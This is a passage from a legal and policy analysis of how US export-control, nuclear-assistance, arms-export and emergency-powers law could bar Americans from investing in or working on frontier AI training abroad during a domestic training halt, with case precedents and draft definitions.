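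This last exception could matter a good deal for AI because several leading Chinese labs publish their models for anyone to download. An American at one of them might argue that the work was always meant for publication. That argument would be weaker for the lab's unpublished training code, or for a version of a model it customized for the army. BIS called the exception a longstanding policy, but the current text states it only for the limits on chip production, so an engineer working on military intelligence would be unwise to rely on it.

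BIS took comments until 27 September 2024 but hadn't adopted the proposal by August 2026, when section 744.6 still contained the old, narrow category. In November 2026 the agency used section number 744.24, which the proposal had set aside for its rule on intelligence agencies, for a different rule. BIS could still adopt the proposal under another number, and Congress has already given it the authority. For now, section 744.6 leaves Americans free to do some work for foreign armed forces and security services that the statute would let BIS place under a license requirement.

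### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires whoever exports or transfers the chips, including a data center's owner or operator, to get a license. Neither the agency's summary of the changes nor the list in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) includes a new limit on the work of US persons.

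The rule applies to companies because they export or transfer chips, so it covers a Malaysian company that transfers them as well as an American company that exports them. An American technician at a Malaysian data center doesn't need a license just for being American, but could still violate an older part of the EAR, which forbids anyone to use or service a controlled item knowing that it was exported or transferred illegally.

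The rule narrows a long-standing gap for cloud services. Since 2009, BIS had held that selling computing power over the internet wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The separate limits on support cover renting out computers, because that is a service. An American cloud company that knowingly rented computers to China's military-intelligence bureau would have needed a license under section 744.6 well before November 2026.

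The rule also formally removed a classification that the Biden administration had created for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS had never enforced it. An American lab sending an advanced model's weights to an office in London, for example, no longer faces that particular control.

### Three Americans abroad

A US citizen who designs chips for a commercial company in Shanghai can usually do so without a license, because the limits on chip production apply to plants that make advanced chips, not to design offices. But a designer who approves sending the finished files to an advanced plant owned by SMIC may be authorizing the transfer of technology for use in production there, which on a literal reading needs a license. A colleague who designs part of the chip but has no say over where the files go faces less risk. Both would need a license if they knew the chip was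 for a military-intelligence agency, and other export controls could apply if they used restricted American design software.

A US citizen who trains a commercial language model in Beijing doesn't need a license for the job itself, provided they don't know of a weapons or military-intelligence use. The lab's chips could still make the work illegal, and may pose more legal risk than the model does. If the American knows that the lab trains on smuggled Nvidia chips, using those chips could violate the EAR even if the model is purely commercial. On the day of its AI training statement, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating the EAR, because Huawei had probably obtained them through unlicensed use of American technology.

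A US citizen may do the same work in Paris. France isn't on the military-intelligence list, and a French lab can buy advanced chips legally. The ban on supporting biological weapons applies in France, but only if the engineer knows that the work might assist such a weapon, and BIS hasn't treated ordinary training of a general-purpose model as meeting that test. Section 744.6 contains no computing threshold, so the work would still be allowed if the Paris lab were training the most capable model in the world.

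## Precedents for banning technical help to foreign programs

An American engineer needs permission from the US energy secretary to help a French company enrich uranium, even though France is an ally with its own nuclear weapons. The same engineer can help a Paris lab train an AI model without permission. Nuclear law is the closest model for a rule that would require permission for AI help too. Arms-export law and sanctions law also restrict technical help to foreigners, and prosecutors have used both against Americans who took their skills abroad.

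### Nuclear assistance

The nuclear rule is Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which implements a section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It requires anyone under US jurisdiction to get authorization before taking part, directly or indirectly, in developing or producing "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) abroad. The rule also applies to ordinary power reactors because they produce plutonium as a byproduct, according to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*.

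The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) defines "assistance" to include instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. An engineer can therefore break the rule without handing over any documents, whether working in Ohio or Shenzhen. The rule also makes American companies responsible for their foreign subsidiaries to the extent that they control them. Similar wording in a halt law would cover Google DeepMind, which falls outside the usual definitions of US person.

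How much permission the engineer needs depends on the country and the type of work. The department has given a "general authorization" for most reactor work in approved destinations, so an American can start without asking and report the work within 30 days. Thailand joined the list in April 2026, bringing it to 51 destinations, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Reactor work anywhere else needs a "specific authorization", which the secretary grants case by case. Help with enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium fuel or heavy water needs one in every country, including France.

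A halt law could copy this special treatment of the most dangerous work by letting Americans build chatbots and business software for foreign companies and requiring permission only for frontier training.

The list of approved destinations would also be worth copying. Before 2015, Part 810 listed the countries that needed specific authorization, and Americans could help with a reactor in any other country. The department then switched to listing approved countries, so a country that nobody has assessed is now restricted by default. Under a halt, the same approach would stop a lab from escaping the rule by moving to a country that regulators hadn't considered.

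Before approving an application, the energy secretary must find that the help would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States", and the State Department must agree. The secretary considers the country's nonproliferation record and whether the country could get comparable help elsewhere. In a halt, almost every applicant could point to a British or Indian engineer willing to do the same job, and a regulator who accepted that argument each time would approve nearly everyone.

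Decisions have been slow. *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined all 89 specific authorizations granted from 2008 to 2013. Each application went through three stages, with median times of 71, 105 and 125 days, and one spent 1,035 days in the first stage. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to decide within 30 days. But the order, published in the Federal Register as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), starts the 30 days only after the department has finished its own analysis, and excludes time spent waiting for the State Department or a foreign government. Delay wouldn't weaken a halt, since engineers can't start work until they're approved, but few people could go a year without a salary while they waited.

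Part 810 allows some help with safety. Under the eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, an American can help a foreign nuclear site during a radiological emergency after notifying the Department of Energy, unless the department objects within 48 hours. Routine safety advice to an existing reactor needs written approval, on a 45-day timetable. The advice can include teaching the plant's staff to estimate the risk of an accident, but it cannot cover how to redesign the plant.

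For decades the Department of Energy barely enforced its Part 810 rules. GAO found that officials analyzed fewer than 10% of exporters' reports in depth and had never taken formal action over a violation. The department's lawyers then concluded that it had no power to impose civil fines. Congress granted that power in 2018. Since February 2023 the department has been able to fine even unintentional violators, at first up to $112,131 per violation per day, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Issues Final Rule for Civil Penalties Under 10 CFR Part 810* (2023).

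The best-known criminal case is Allen Ho's. Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalized US citizen, consulted for the state-controlled company China General Nuclear Power. From 1997 to 2016, he recruited American experts to help the company design reactor components, and helped arrange their payments and trips to China. The company wanted to save time and money on research, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to Serve Twenty-Four Months in Federal Prison*. Ho pleaded guilty and received two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. CNN (2017) called the case a rare use of the Atomic Energy Act.

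Ho had been recruiting for 19 years when prosecutors charged him. Reactors take so long to build that prosecutors could still hope to disrupt the work. A frontier lab can train a model in a few months, so a prosecution even two years late would punish the engineer without slowing the lab.

### Defense services for an Emirati company

The State Department's arms-export rules require Americans to get approval before providing "defense services". These include helping a foreigner design, build, maintain or use anything on the US list of military goods. Approval is usually through a technical assistance agreement, which covers named parties and a described project. The requirement applies even if the American uses only public information. An American who used an online manual to teach a foreign army to repair a missile would still need approval.

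*Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) describes in detail a case in which the limits of such an agreement were decisive. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore company, to help build its cyber-intelligence service. CyberPoint got the State Department's approval and staffed the project with more than a dozen former US intelligence workers. In late 2015 the Emirates transferred the project to DarkMatter, a local company, and some of the Americans moved with it.

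CyberPoint had warned Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke that they would need a new authorization, but they didn't get one. At DarkMatter, they helped buy and use "zero-click" exploits, which break into a phone without any action by its owner.

In September 2021 the three settled criminal charges of violating arms-export and computer-fraud law. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, according to Gephardt Daily. They also gave up their security clearances for life and accepted permanent limits on their employment, according to a summary by George Mason University. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. The State Department later barred them from arms-export work for three years.

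The settlement was lenient for people who had ignored a direct warning. Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, think prosecutors were worried about proving that the men knew they were breaking the law. Some of the forbidden spying had reportedly begun at CyberPoint, so the men could have said their work at DarkMatter looked no different from work they had believed was legal. Many colleagues had also done similar things without facing charges.

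An AI rule would run into the same problem if hundreds of engineers moved abroad and regulators charged only a few. If regulators sent each engineer leaving a halted lab a notice explaining which jobs needed permission, those engineers would find it much harder to claim they didn't know the rule.

The case also led a House committee to propose barring former intelligence workers from certain jobs for 30 months after they left the government, and Congress passed a version of this in 2022. The restriction depends on what people learned in their old jobs. An AI equivalent would cover engineers who had worked on frontier training at a halted American lab, but not an American student who joined a Paris start-up straight from university. It would affect far fewer people than a rule for all US persons, but they would be the ones foreign labs most wanted to hire.

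### The Griffith case

US sanctions forbid Americans to provide North Korea with almost any goods, services or technology without a license from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC says its sanctions also apply to US persons abroad.

Virgil Griffith, an American programmer living in Singapore, worked for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency network. The State Department refused him permission to visit North Korea, but he went anyway in April 2019 and spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the sanctions. They argued that the talk and the discussions around it showed North Koreans how to use cryptocurrency to launder money and evade sanctions.

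Griffith's lawyers replied that the talk contained only general information available online. IEEPA exempts "informational materials" from the president's control, and the lawyers also argued that the First Amendment protected the speech. But Treasury's rules don't exempt business consulting or material created for the transaction. On that reading, a talk prepared for one audience can be a service even if every fact in it is public.

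The judge declined to dismiss the charge. Griffith pleaded guilty in September 2021, so no jury ruled on the public-information defense. In April 2022 the judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, and later cut the term to 56 months.

Even after it was reduced, Griffith's sentence was more than twice Ho's, although the conspiracy mostly involved a single conference. North Korea's nuclear program explains much of the difference. Griffith's intent was also easier to show than the Emirati defendants', because he had told an acquaintance that North Korea was probably interested in avoiding sanctions.

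The case shows how far a ban on "services" can extend, but a ban that broad would be a poor fit for a halt because it would stop an American from giving a Paris lab legal advice or fixing its payroll system. Treasury has also had trouble separating services from ordinary scientific publishing. In 2003 it told the IEEE, an international engineering society, that editing papers by Iranian authors required a license, then reversed itself the next year after publishers protested.

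### Hawley's bill on AI research with China

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the most direct attempt to apply such a ban to AI. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot topped the American app charts, he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. It would also bar US persons from doing AI research and development in China or with a broad range of Chinese companies and institutions, and from investing in any of those that work on AI.

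Fines would be up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company, which could also lose federal contracts and grants for five years. Anyone who broke the trade bans could face up to 20 years in prison under existing export law.

Critics pointed out that the ban on imports could make it a crime to download DeepSeek's free model. They also feared the bill would harm open-source software and joint research, since anything an American publishes online is available in China. The bill has no computing threshold. It could punish an American for working with a Beijing hospital on software for reading X-rays, but not for moving to Paris to train the world's most powerful model.

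The Senate referred the bill to committee and hasn't voted on it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Congress has since passed the COINS Act, which restricts investment more narrowly.

In September 2025, the House added a milder restriction on research, the SAFE Research Act (unrelated to the SAFE AI Act), to its annual defense bill. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborated with certain institutions in China and other adversary countries. Universities objected, and negotiators dropped it from the final law. It would have had little effect on engineers at frontier labs, who don't depend on federal grants. No later bill appears to have revived Hawley's outright ban on research.

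### How well the nuclear model fits AI

Part 810's treatment of working knowledge would suit AI well, but the conditions that make the rule manageable are harder to reproduce. Nuclear engineers have few possible employers, and most of those have lawyers who understand export rules. Governments license the reactors these engineers work on, and in many countries international inspectors visit them. An AI engineer in Lisbon can run a training job in a Norwegian data center from a laptop, and may never have had legal advice on export rules.

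The caseload would also be larger. The Energy Department granted about 15 specific authorizations a year in the period GAO studied. Suppose a halt put 2,000 American engineers out of work and a tenth of them applied to join foreign labs. The regulator would have 200 applications at once, more than twice the number the department approved in six years.

Nuclear and arms regulators can also list the technology they control. A centrifuge for enriching uranium is useful for little else, but engineers train large and small models with much of the same software and mathematics. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to foreign atomic energy activities* explicitly extended Part 810 to certain accelerator systems, which could produce nuclear material, after accelerators had begun to move from basic research into practical use. The department could still name a machine in that case, whereas an AI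 rule would have to describe the purpose of the work, which is much harder for an outsider to observe.

Published research is the biggest difficulty. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the EAR don't apply to publicly available technology and software. Part 810 likewise exempts public information and "fundamental research", work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. This exemption could defeat a similar rule for AI if labs that release their models claimed it for all their work.

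Under the Energy Department's test for such claims, company-sponsored university research is exempt if the university is free to publish all of it, but not if the company can first remove its trade secrets. An American's work at DeepSeek would fail this test because the lab withholds its training data and much of its training code.

### Defining assistance to frontier training

A halt law that borrowed from these rules could define the restricted activity this way:

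> A person assists frontier training by doing technical or managerial work for a particular foreign developer, paid or unpaid, while knowing or having reason to know that the work will help the developer train a model above the limit. Anyone who does such work for a developer on the government's list is presumed to know this.

The words "for a particular foreign developer" separate help from publication. The Energy Department warns that analysis of public information can fall under Part 810 if the analysis isn't public, and the arms rules and the Griffith prosecution rest on a similar idea. An American could publish a better training method but couldn't spend a week in Paris helping one lab apply it. The published method might help the lab more than the visit would, but banning publication would be much more drastic and would face much stronger free-speech objections.

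Under the presumption about listed developers, engineers could not defend themselves just by saying that nobody mentioned how large the next model would be. They could still rebut the presumption by showing that their work had nothing to do with large models.

With some explicit exceptions added, the definition would sort common kinds of work as follows:

| Work by an American | Restricted? | Reason |
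|---|---|---|
| Planning or running a very large training run | Yes | It is the activity that the halt is meant to stop |
| Reinforcement learning on a model over the limit | Yes | It can add much of the model's skill |
| Writing private training software or preparing data for the run | Yes | The lab needs both to train the model |
| Recruiting or managing the training team | Yes | Otherwise someone like Ho could supply a whole team |
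| Publishing a paper or releasing code to everyone | No | It doesn't serve one developer |
| Teaching a university course or reviewing a paper | No | It is ordinary academic work |
| Adapting a small model for a hospital | No | The model is below the limit |
| Accounting, legal advice or catering | No | It isn't technical or managerial work on training |
| Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities | No, but the American must report it | It serves the purpose of the halt |
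| Retraining a model over the limit to make it safer | Only with permission | It can also make the model more capable |

The last two rows follow Part 810's distinction between assessing a reactor's risks and redesigning it. The distinction is less clear in AI. A tester who reports that a model fails at a kind of task also tells the lab what to work on next, and the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can also make it better at following instructions. A regulator could let Americans send test results to the lab's safety staff and the lab's government, but require them to get permission before helping fix the problems they found.

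Engineers who run only small experiments are another hard case. Labs often test a new method on small models before using it in an expensive run, so these engineers may contribute a great deal to a model above the limit without ever working on it directly. The definition covers them because it is based on what their work will help the lab do. An exemption based on the size of their own experiments would let a lab hire Americans for nearly all its research and leave only the final run to foreigners.

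Open-source software is a harder case. Suppose an American maintains a free program that coordinates thousands of chips, and an engineer at a listed lab reports a fault that appears only in very large runs. If the American fixes it in the public version, everyone gets the fix, but perhaps only that lab needs it. Exempting all public code would encourage labs to get private help through public requests, but restricting the fix would force volunteers to investigate everyone who reports a bug. The exemption is probably better, as long as it doesn't cover private calls or paid support.

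Some engineers would still be unsure whether a job needed permission. Part 810 lets anyone ask the Energy Department for advice, which it normally gives within 30 days, but only a written interpretation from its general counsel binds the department. An engineer with a job offer in Paris would need a binding answer before the offer expired.

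## Legal powers for extending the rules during a halt

The president could probably bar Americans from funding or joining an AI lab in Paris within days, without a new law, by declaring a national emergency under IEEPA. The order would face a serious court challenge, because IEEPA deals with foreign threats and American labs would have helped create this threat. The export-control statute and the COINS Act provide firmer authority, but that authority is much narrower outside China.

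### What IEEPA lets a president do

Before using IEEPA, a president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from abroad, and the president must declare a national emergency over it. Under the US Code, the president can use these powers only to deal with that threat and must make a new declaration to use them against a new threat.

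The 2023 order behind the outbound program declares an emergency about military rivals such as China. France isn't one, so the president couldn't add it to that order. A halt order would need to declare its own emergency, perhaps over foreign labs training dangerously capable AI models.

Once the emergency is declared, the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* allows the president to prohibit anyone under US jurisdiction from dealing in property in which a foreign government, company or citizen has an interest. New shares in a French company clearly count as such property, and a separate clause covers bank payments in which a foreigner has an interest. An order could therefore stop both the California fund's purchase of shares in the Paris lab and the bank transfer to pay for them.

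A job can also count as property, though less obviously. Treasury's sanctions rules generally define property to include services and contracts of any kind, and a French lab has an interest in its contract with an American engineer. In April 2022 President Biden used IEEPA to ban new American investment in Russia and let Treasury ban whole categories of services to people there. Treasury started with accounting, management consulting and help with setting up companies, and added quantum computing that September. A halt order could ban services for frontier training in the same way.

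The president could instead put the lab on Treasury's main sanctions list, which would freeze its American assets and bar Americans from almost all dealings with it. That would stop Americans even from doing the lab's accounts or buying its chatbot, so an order limited to investment and training work would suit a halt better.

An IEEPA order can take effect on the day the president signs it. Biden's 2023 order took almost 17 months to restrict anyone because it left the details to Treasury, which asked for public comments twice. The president can also require people to report covered transactions under oath, so a milder first step would be to make Americans disclose their investments in foreign labs and their jobs there.

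Congress gets a report immediately and another every six months. The first must explain why the threat is foreign, which countries the order targets and why it targets them. Congress can end the emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so opponents would usually need a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### What the tariff decision implies

In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every trading partner. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, which includes tariffs, and the majority concluded that the words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA did not delegate that power to the president.

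The Supreme Court's reasoning against the tariffs doesn't apply to an investment ban, because a ban raises no revenue. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what IEEPA does allow. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes a passage in which the dissenters observed that neither the plaintiffs nor the majority disputed the president's power to embargo all imports from a country. A president who can do that can presumably also forbid Americans to buy shares in one of that country's companies.

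A month before the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, Smith and Toussaint warned in *Tariffs and sanctions* (2026) that the ruling could unsettle both sanctions and outbound investment restrictions, depending on how the justices wrote it. After the decision, Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) concluded that the ruling left the president's power to impose sanctions mostly untouched.

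Opponents of a halt order could still invoke the "major questions" doctrine, on which Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied in the decision. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress to exercise a power of great economic and political significance. The three refused to make an exception for emergencies or for tariffs' effects on foreign affairs. They also gave weight to the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its first half century.

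Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, argues that outbound investment restrictions based on IEEPA are among the measures most vulnerable to this reasoning. The president has no independent constitutional power to decide where Americans invest, so the restrictions would have no other legal basis if IEEPA did not authorize them. Del Terzo also calls the 2023 order a novel use of IEEPA and considers export controls safer because Congress wrote a more specific statute for them.

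The 2023 order was less novel than it looks, because presidents had already used IEEPA to restrict Americans' investments. Bill Clinton used it to ban new American investment in Iran in 1995, and Donald Trump used it in 2020 to stop Americans from buying securities of companies linked to the Chinese military. The 2023 order was unusual mainly because it selected investments by technology. An order against French labs would be a bigger departure, since it would restrict Americans' dealings with an ally's companies over work that is legal in that country.

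The votes also favor the government. Only three justices joined the part of the opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. The three dissenters thought the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs. The other three relied on the ordinary meaning of IEEPA's text, which includes the words "prohibit" and "transactions". A challenger would have to persuade at least two of those six that an investment ban goes too far. The money at stake would be far less than the trillions the government attributed to the tariffs, although the Court has applied the doctrine to measures costing billions.

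### Whether a safety halt answers a foreign threat

A challenger would have a better argument that the threat is largely domestic. A safety halt assumes that models above some level are dangerous whoever trains them, and before the halt, American labs were closest to training them. Even when applied in Paris, the order would target American money and American engineers. The challenger would also quote the Supreme Court's summary of IEEPA as requiring a threat that originates "primarily" abroad, which is stricter than the statute's own "substantial part".

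The government's best reply is that once American labs have stopped, every lab still training above the limit is abroad, so the remaining danger has a foreign source. The same order would be much harder to defend if American labs were still training. The American money involved doesn't make the threat domestic, because the outbound program is also based on the premise that American investors can help a foreign danger grow.

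Presidents have also used IEEPA for some loosely defined emergencies. After the main export-control law expired in 2001, presidents kept export controls in force for 17 years by declaring emergencies, as Del Terzo recounts. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts couldn't review an emergency declaration. The justices decided the case without ruling on whether trade deficits were a genuine emergency.

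Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the US trade court had rejected the drug tariffs for another reason. IEEPA lets a president "deal with" a threat, and the court thought those tariffs only pressured other governments to deal with it. A ban on funding a dangerous training run would address the danger much more directly. The president could support the ban with classified evidence about the lab and show it to the judge without showing the challenger.

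The government would probably win, but a judge who doubted that frontier training was dangerous could find many grounds to rule against it. Congress could also remove the option by accident, because the July FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders under the Act the only way to limit a frontier developer's work over imminent catastrophic risk.

### What export controls and the COINS Act could add

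AI training isn't on Congress's list of activities that BIS can restrict. But the agency could try the reasoning it used for Chinese chip plants in 2022 and announce that training any model above some level "could involve" support for biological weapons. The U.S. Code requires a license for activities that "may support" the development of such weapons, which gives BIS some discretion. The limits on biological weapons apply in every country, including France.

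That would be hard to defend for an ordinary general-purpose model, but easier if tests had shown that a lab's last model could help someone make a pathogen and the lab was training a stronger one. Congress has exempted most BIS decisions under the export-control statute from the usual court review of agency rules, so a challenger would have to argue that the agency had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

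Congress could settle the matter with a very short amendment. In 2022 it extended the list to foreign security services by inserting the words "security, or", according to the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. If Congress added AI training above a set limit to the list, BIS could apply its existing licensing and notice system to the engineer in Paris.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more freedom to restrict technology than to restrict people. The U.S. Code directs the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies it identifies through a process that includes public comment. Commerce could use this power to require a license for sending unpublished training code or technical data to any country, including France. The engineer could then face export-control penalties for taking a former employer's methods to Paris, but could still take the job and rely on general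 skill. BIS's *General Prohibitions* explains that the Export Administration Regulations allow whatever they don't expressly restrict.

The COINS Act can't support a worldwide halt. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* lists the six countries it covers and doesn't let Treasury add more. Treasury can add technologies, and WilmerHale points out that the October proposal would add biotechnology, which the act doesn't mention. But any added technology must enable the military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities of one of the six countries. Treasury could keep tightening the rules for a Beijing lab, but they still wouldn't reach a Paris lab with no Chinese ties.

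The act also expires on 18 December 2032 unless Congress extends it, according to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on investments* (2025).

Opponents of an IEEPA order could argue that Congress debated outbound investment for years and listed six countries in the act, so a president can't add France by declaring an emergency. The government could point to a clause in the act that preserves the president's power to sanction foreigners under IEEPA, but that clause limits only how courts read the section on Chinese defense and surveillance companies, which weakens the argument. Still, the act doesn't take away any of the president's IEEPA powers, and courts are reluctant to find that Congress repealed a power without saying so.

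### Publishing a method and working for a lab

Congress exempted several activities from IEEPA that matter to engineers. According to the U.S. Code, the president can't use it to regulate, even indirectly:

- personal communication that doesn't transfer anything of value;
- the import or export of information or "informational materials", such as publications, films and photographs;
- transactions that ordinarily go with travel, including living expenses abroad.

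An order could forbid an engineer from working for a Paris lab, but it couldn't stop the engineer from moving to Paris, renting an apartment, and having dinner with people who work at the lab. It also couldn't stop the engineer from posting a paper on a better training method, even if the lab's staff read it.

In 2020 Trump tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok under IEEPA, but federal judges blocked the ban because it would have restricted informational materials, which the law exempts. An American working at DeepSeek or Mistral, which both publish models for anyone to download, could argue that a ban on such work indirectly restricts the publication of information. The government would answer that it was regulating a job, and that Treasury has long treated work made to order for a foreign client as a service.

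IEEPA's exemption restricts presidents but not Congress. After the TikTok ban failed, Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale of the app, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A halt statute would likewise be free of the exemption that limits IEEPA orders.

Similar exemptions apply to export controls on goods, software and technology. BIS has added broader ones in the EAR, which exclude material that anyone can obtain and redistribute freely, as well as "fundamental research", provided the researchers have accepted no restrictions on it for commercial or national-security reasons. BIS wrote these exclusions itself, so it could narrow them without new legislation. If it did, the First Amendment would be the main protection for publication.

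The best-known case on this began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classified it as a munition and told him he needed a license to publish the source code. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. An appeals court panel agreed in 1999, holding that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse permission and no firm deadline for deciding.

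The panel's decision is famous but has limited legal force, because the appeals court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed but gave the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. Model weights would be harder to defend as protected speech, because nobody can read them as an explanation of anything.

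Bernstein wanted to publish to everyone, which is very different from writing private code for one employer. The closest precedent for private work is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach two foreign groups on the US terrorism list how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on that help, even though the help was entirely speech. The plaintiffs could still say whatever they liked on their own, but they couldn't provide training or advice in coordination with the groups.

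By the same reasoning, an engineer could publish a training method but not spend a month making it work at the Paris lab. Opponents would reply that a French software company isn't a terrorist group and that the justices stressed the special danger of helping one. They could also cite a more recent case, described by ASU College of Law, over IEEPA sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC). Human-rights advocates sued because the sanctions made them stop giving the ICC legal analysis and policy expertise. In July 2025 a federal judge blocked the government from enforcing the sanctions against them, finding that the ban probably restricted more speech than its purpose required.

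A halt order would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it covered only help with very large training runs. Much of that work is conduct, such as operating thousands of chips or managing a team, which the government can regulate more freely than speech. The rest is code and advice, and opponents would argue that the order singled those out because of their subject. Courts would probably uphold a narrow ban on private work for a lab, though under *Humanitarian Law Project* that outcome is more certain for a lab tied to an enemy than for one in France.

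A ban on publishing would probably fail unless the government could show that a particular paper posed a grave danger. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A training method posted online would be even harder to contain.

### Training through a foreign subsidiary

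If a halted American company told its British subsidiary to do the next training run in London, the outbound program wouldn't stop it, because Britain isn't a listed country. Whether the run was barred would depend first on the halt law. An order under the July FRONTIER Act would bind the developer's affiliates, which should include the subsidiary. A law that banned training without mentioning foreign conduct might not cover the subsidiary's run.

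If the halt law left this gap, IEEPA would be the strongest way to close it. The subsidiary is a British company, so its property counts as foreign-owned even though Americans own all its shares. The president could forbid the parent from funding, directing or sending staff to help with frontier training in London. The order could also bind the subsidiary, as the sanctions rule from the Iranian hostage crisis bound foreign subsidiaries. Binding the parent would be simpler, because it is in the United States and chooses the subsidiary's directors.

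Export controls would help mainly if the company's London office still lacked the code, the model weights or enough chips. Sending code from San Francisco to London is an export even when both offices belong to one company. The U.S. Code also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner abroad as a reexport, so controls would also cover an American manager in London who explained the code to a British colleague. But BIS would first have to restrict the code and technical data, and in November 2026 it removed its only specific control on model weights.

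BIS has more influence over a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi than over one in Britain, because advanced chips generally need a license to go to the United Arab Emirates but not to Britain. The U.S. Code allows the Commerce Department to put conditions on export licenses and to suspend or revoke them. BIS could make future licenses conditional on nobody using the chips for training above the limit. Revoking an existing license would stop further shipments under it but wouldn't disable the chips already in the data center.

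The company might try to sell the subsidiary instead. If an Emirati fund bought the London office, the American parent would no longer control it, and only the rules on investment and employment would apply to Americans who dealt with it. The president could use IEEPA to block the sale, since the buyer is foreign, but would have to act before it closed.

Local courts can also block US orders to foreign subsidiaries. In the 1960s an American company owned about two-thirds of the trailer maker Fruehauf-France, which had agreed to supply trailers for export to China. The US Treasury ordered the American parent to have the contract cancelled. The French directors went to court in Paris, and the court appointed an administrator to run the company and carry out the contract. Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders who could start a similar case. An American lab that shared ownership of a training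 center with an Emirati state company would be more vulnerable.

### Three labs compared

The table assumes that the halt law covers only training in the United States. The Chinese lab has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, and the French and Emirati labs have no Chinese ties. None of the three is known to do weapons or military-intelligence work. The last column covers an American company's own subsidiary that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations in the same country as the lab.

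| Lab | New US investment | US citizen's employment | Training by a US company's subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | **Barred now**, apart from public shares and other exceptions | **Possible by executive action**, under IEEPA | **Barred now** if the operation is new |
| French | **Possible by executive action**, with a new IEEPA emergency | **Possible by executive action**, with a new IEEPA emergency | **Possible by executive action**, through an IEEPA order to the parent |
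| Emirati | **Possible by executive action**, with a new IEEPA emergency | **Possible by executive action**, with a new IEEPA emergency | **Possible by executive action**, through IEEPA or conditions on chip licenses |

Nothing in the table strictly needs a new statute, but only because IEEPA is so broad. If courts rejected the emergency declaration, restricting investment in the French and Emirati labs would require new legislation. So would a general ban on working for them, unless BIS's biological-weapons argument succeeded. Export controls would still give the government some power over the subsidiaries.

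The Chinese lab's American employees would be the easiest to restrict. The 2023 emergency already concerns Chinese AI, and the Treasury Department lists an August 2025 notice continuing it. While the emergency remains in force, a president could extend an order based on it from investment to employment, but would have to justify the extension by China's military and intelligence ambitions rather than the general danger of large models.

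The COINS Act exempts some intra-company transfers of money that support work an American company's subsidiary in China was doing before Treasury's new rules take effect. Depending on how Treasury writes those rules, an American company with an established AI team in Beijing might be able to keep funding that team.

### The cost of applying the rules to allies

The United States has tried to control its companies' European subsidiaries before. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan extended sanctions over a Soviet gas pipeline to cover the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The French government ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors anyway, and the United States responded by cutting the subsidiary off from American exports. Britain also told companies not to comply. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

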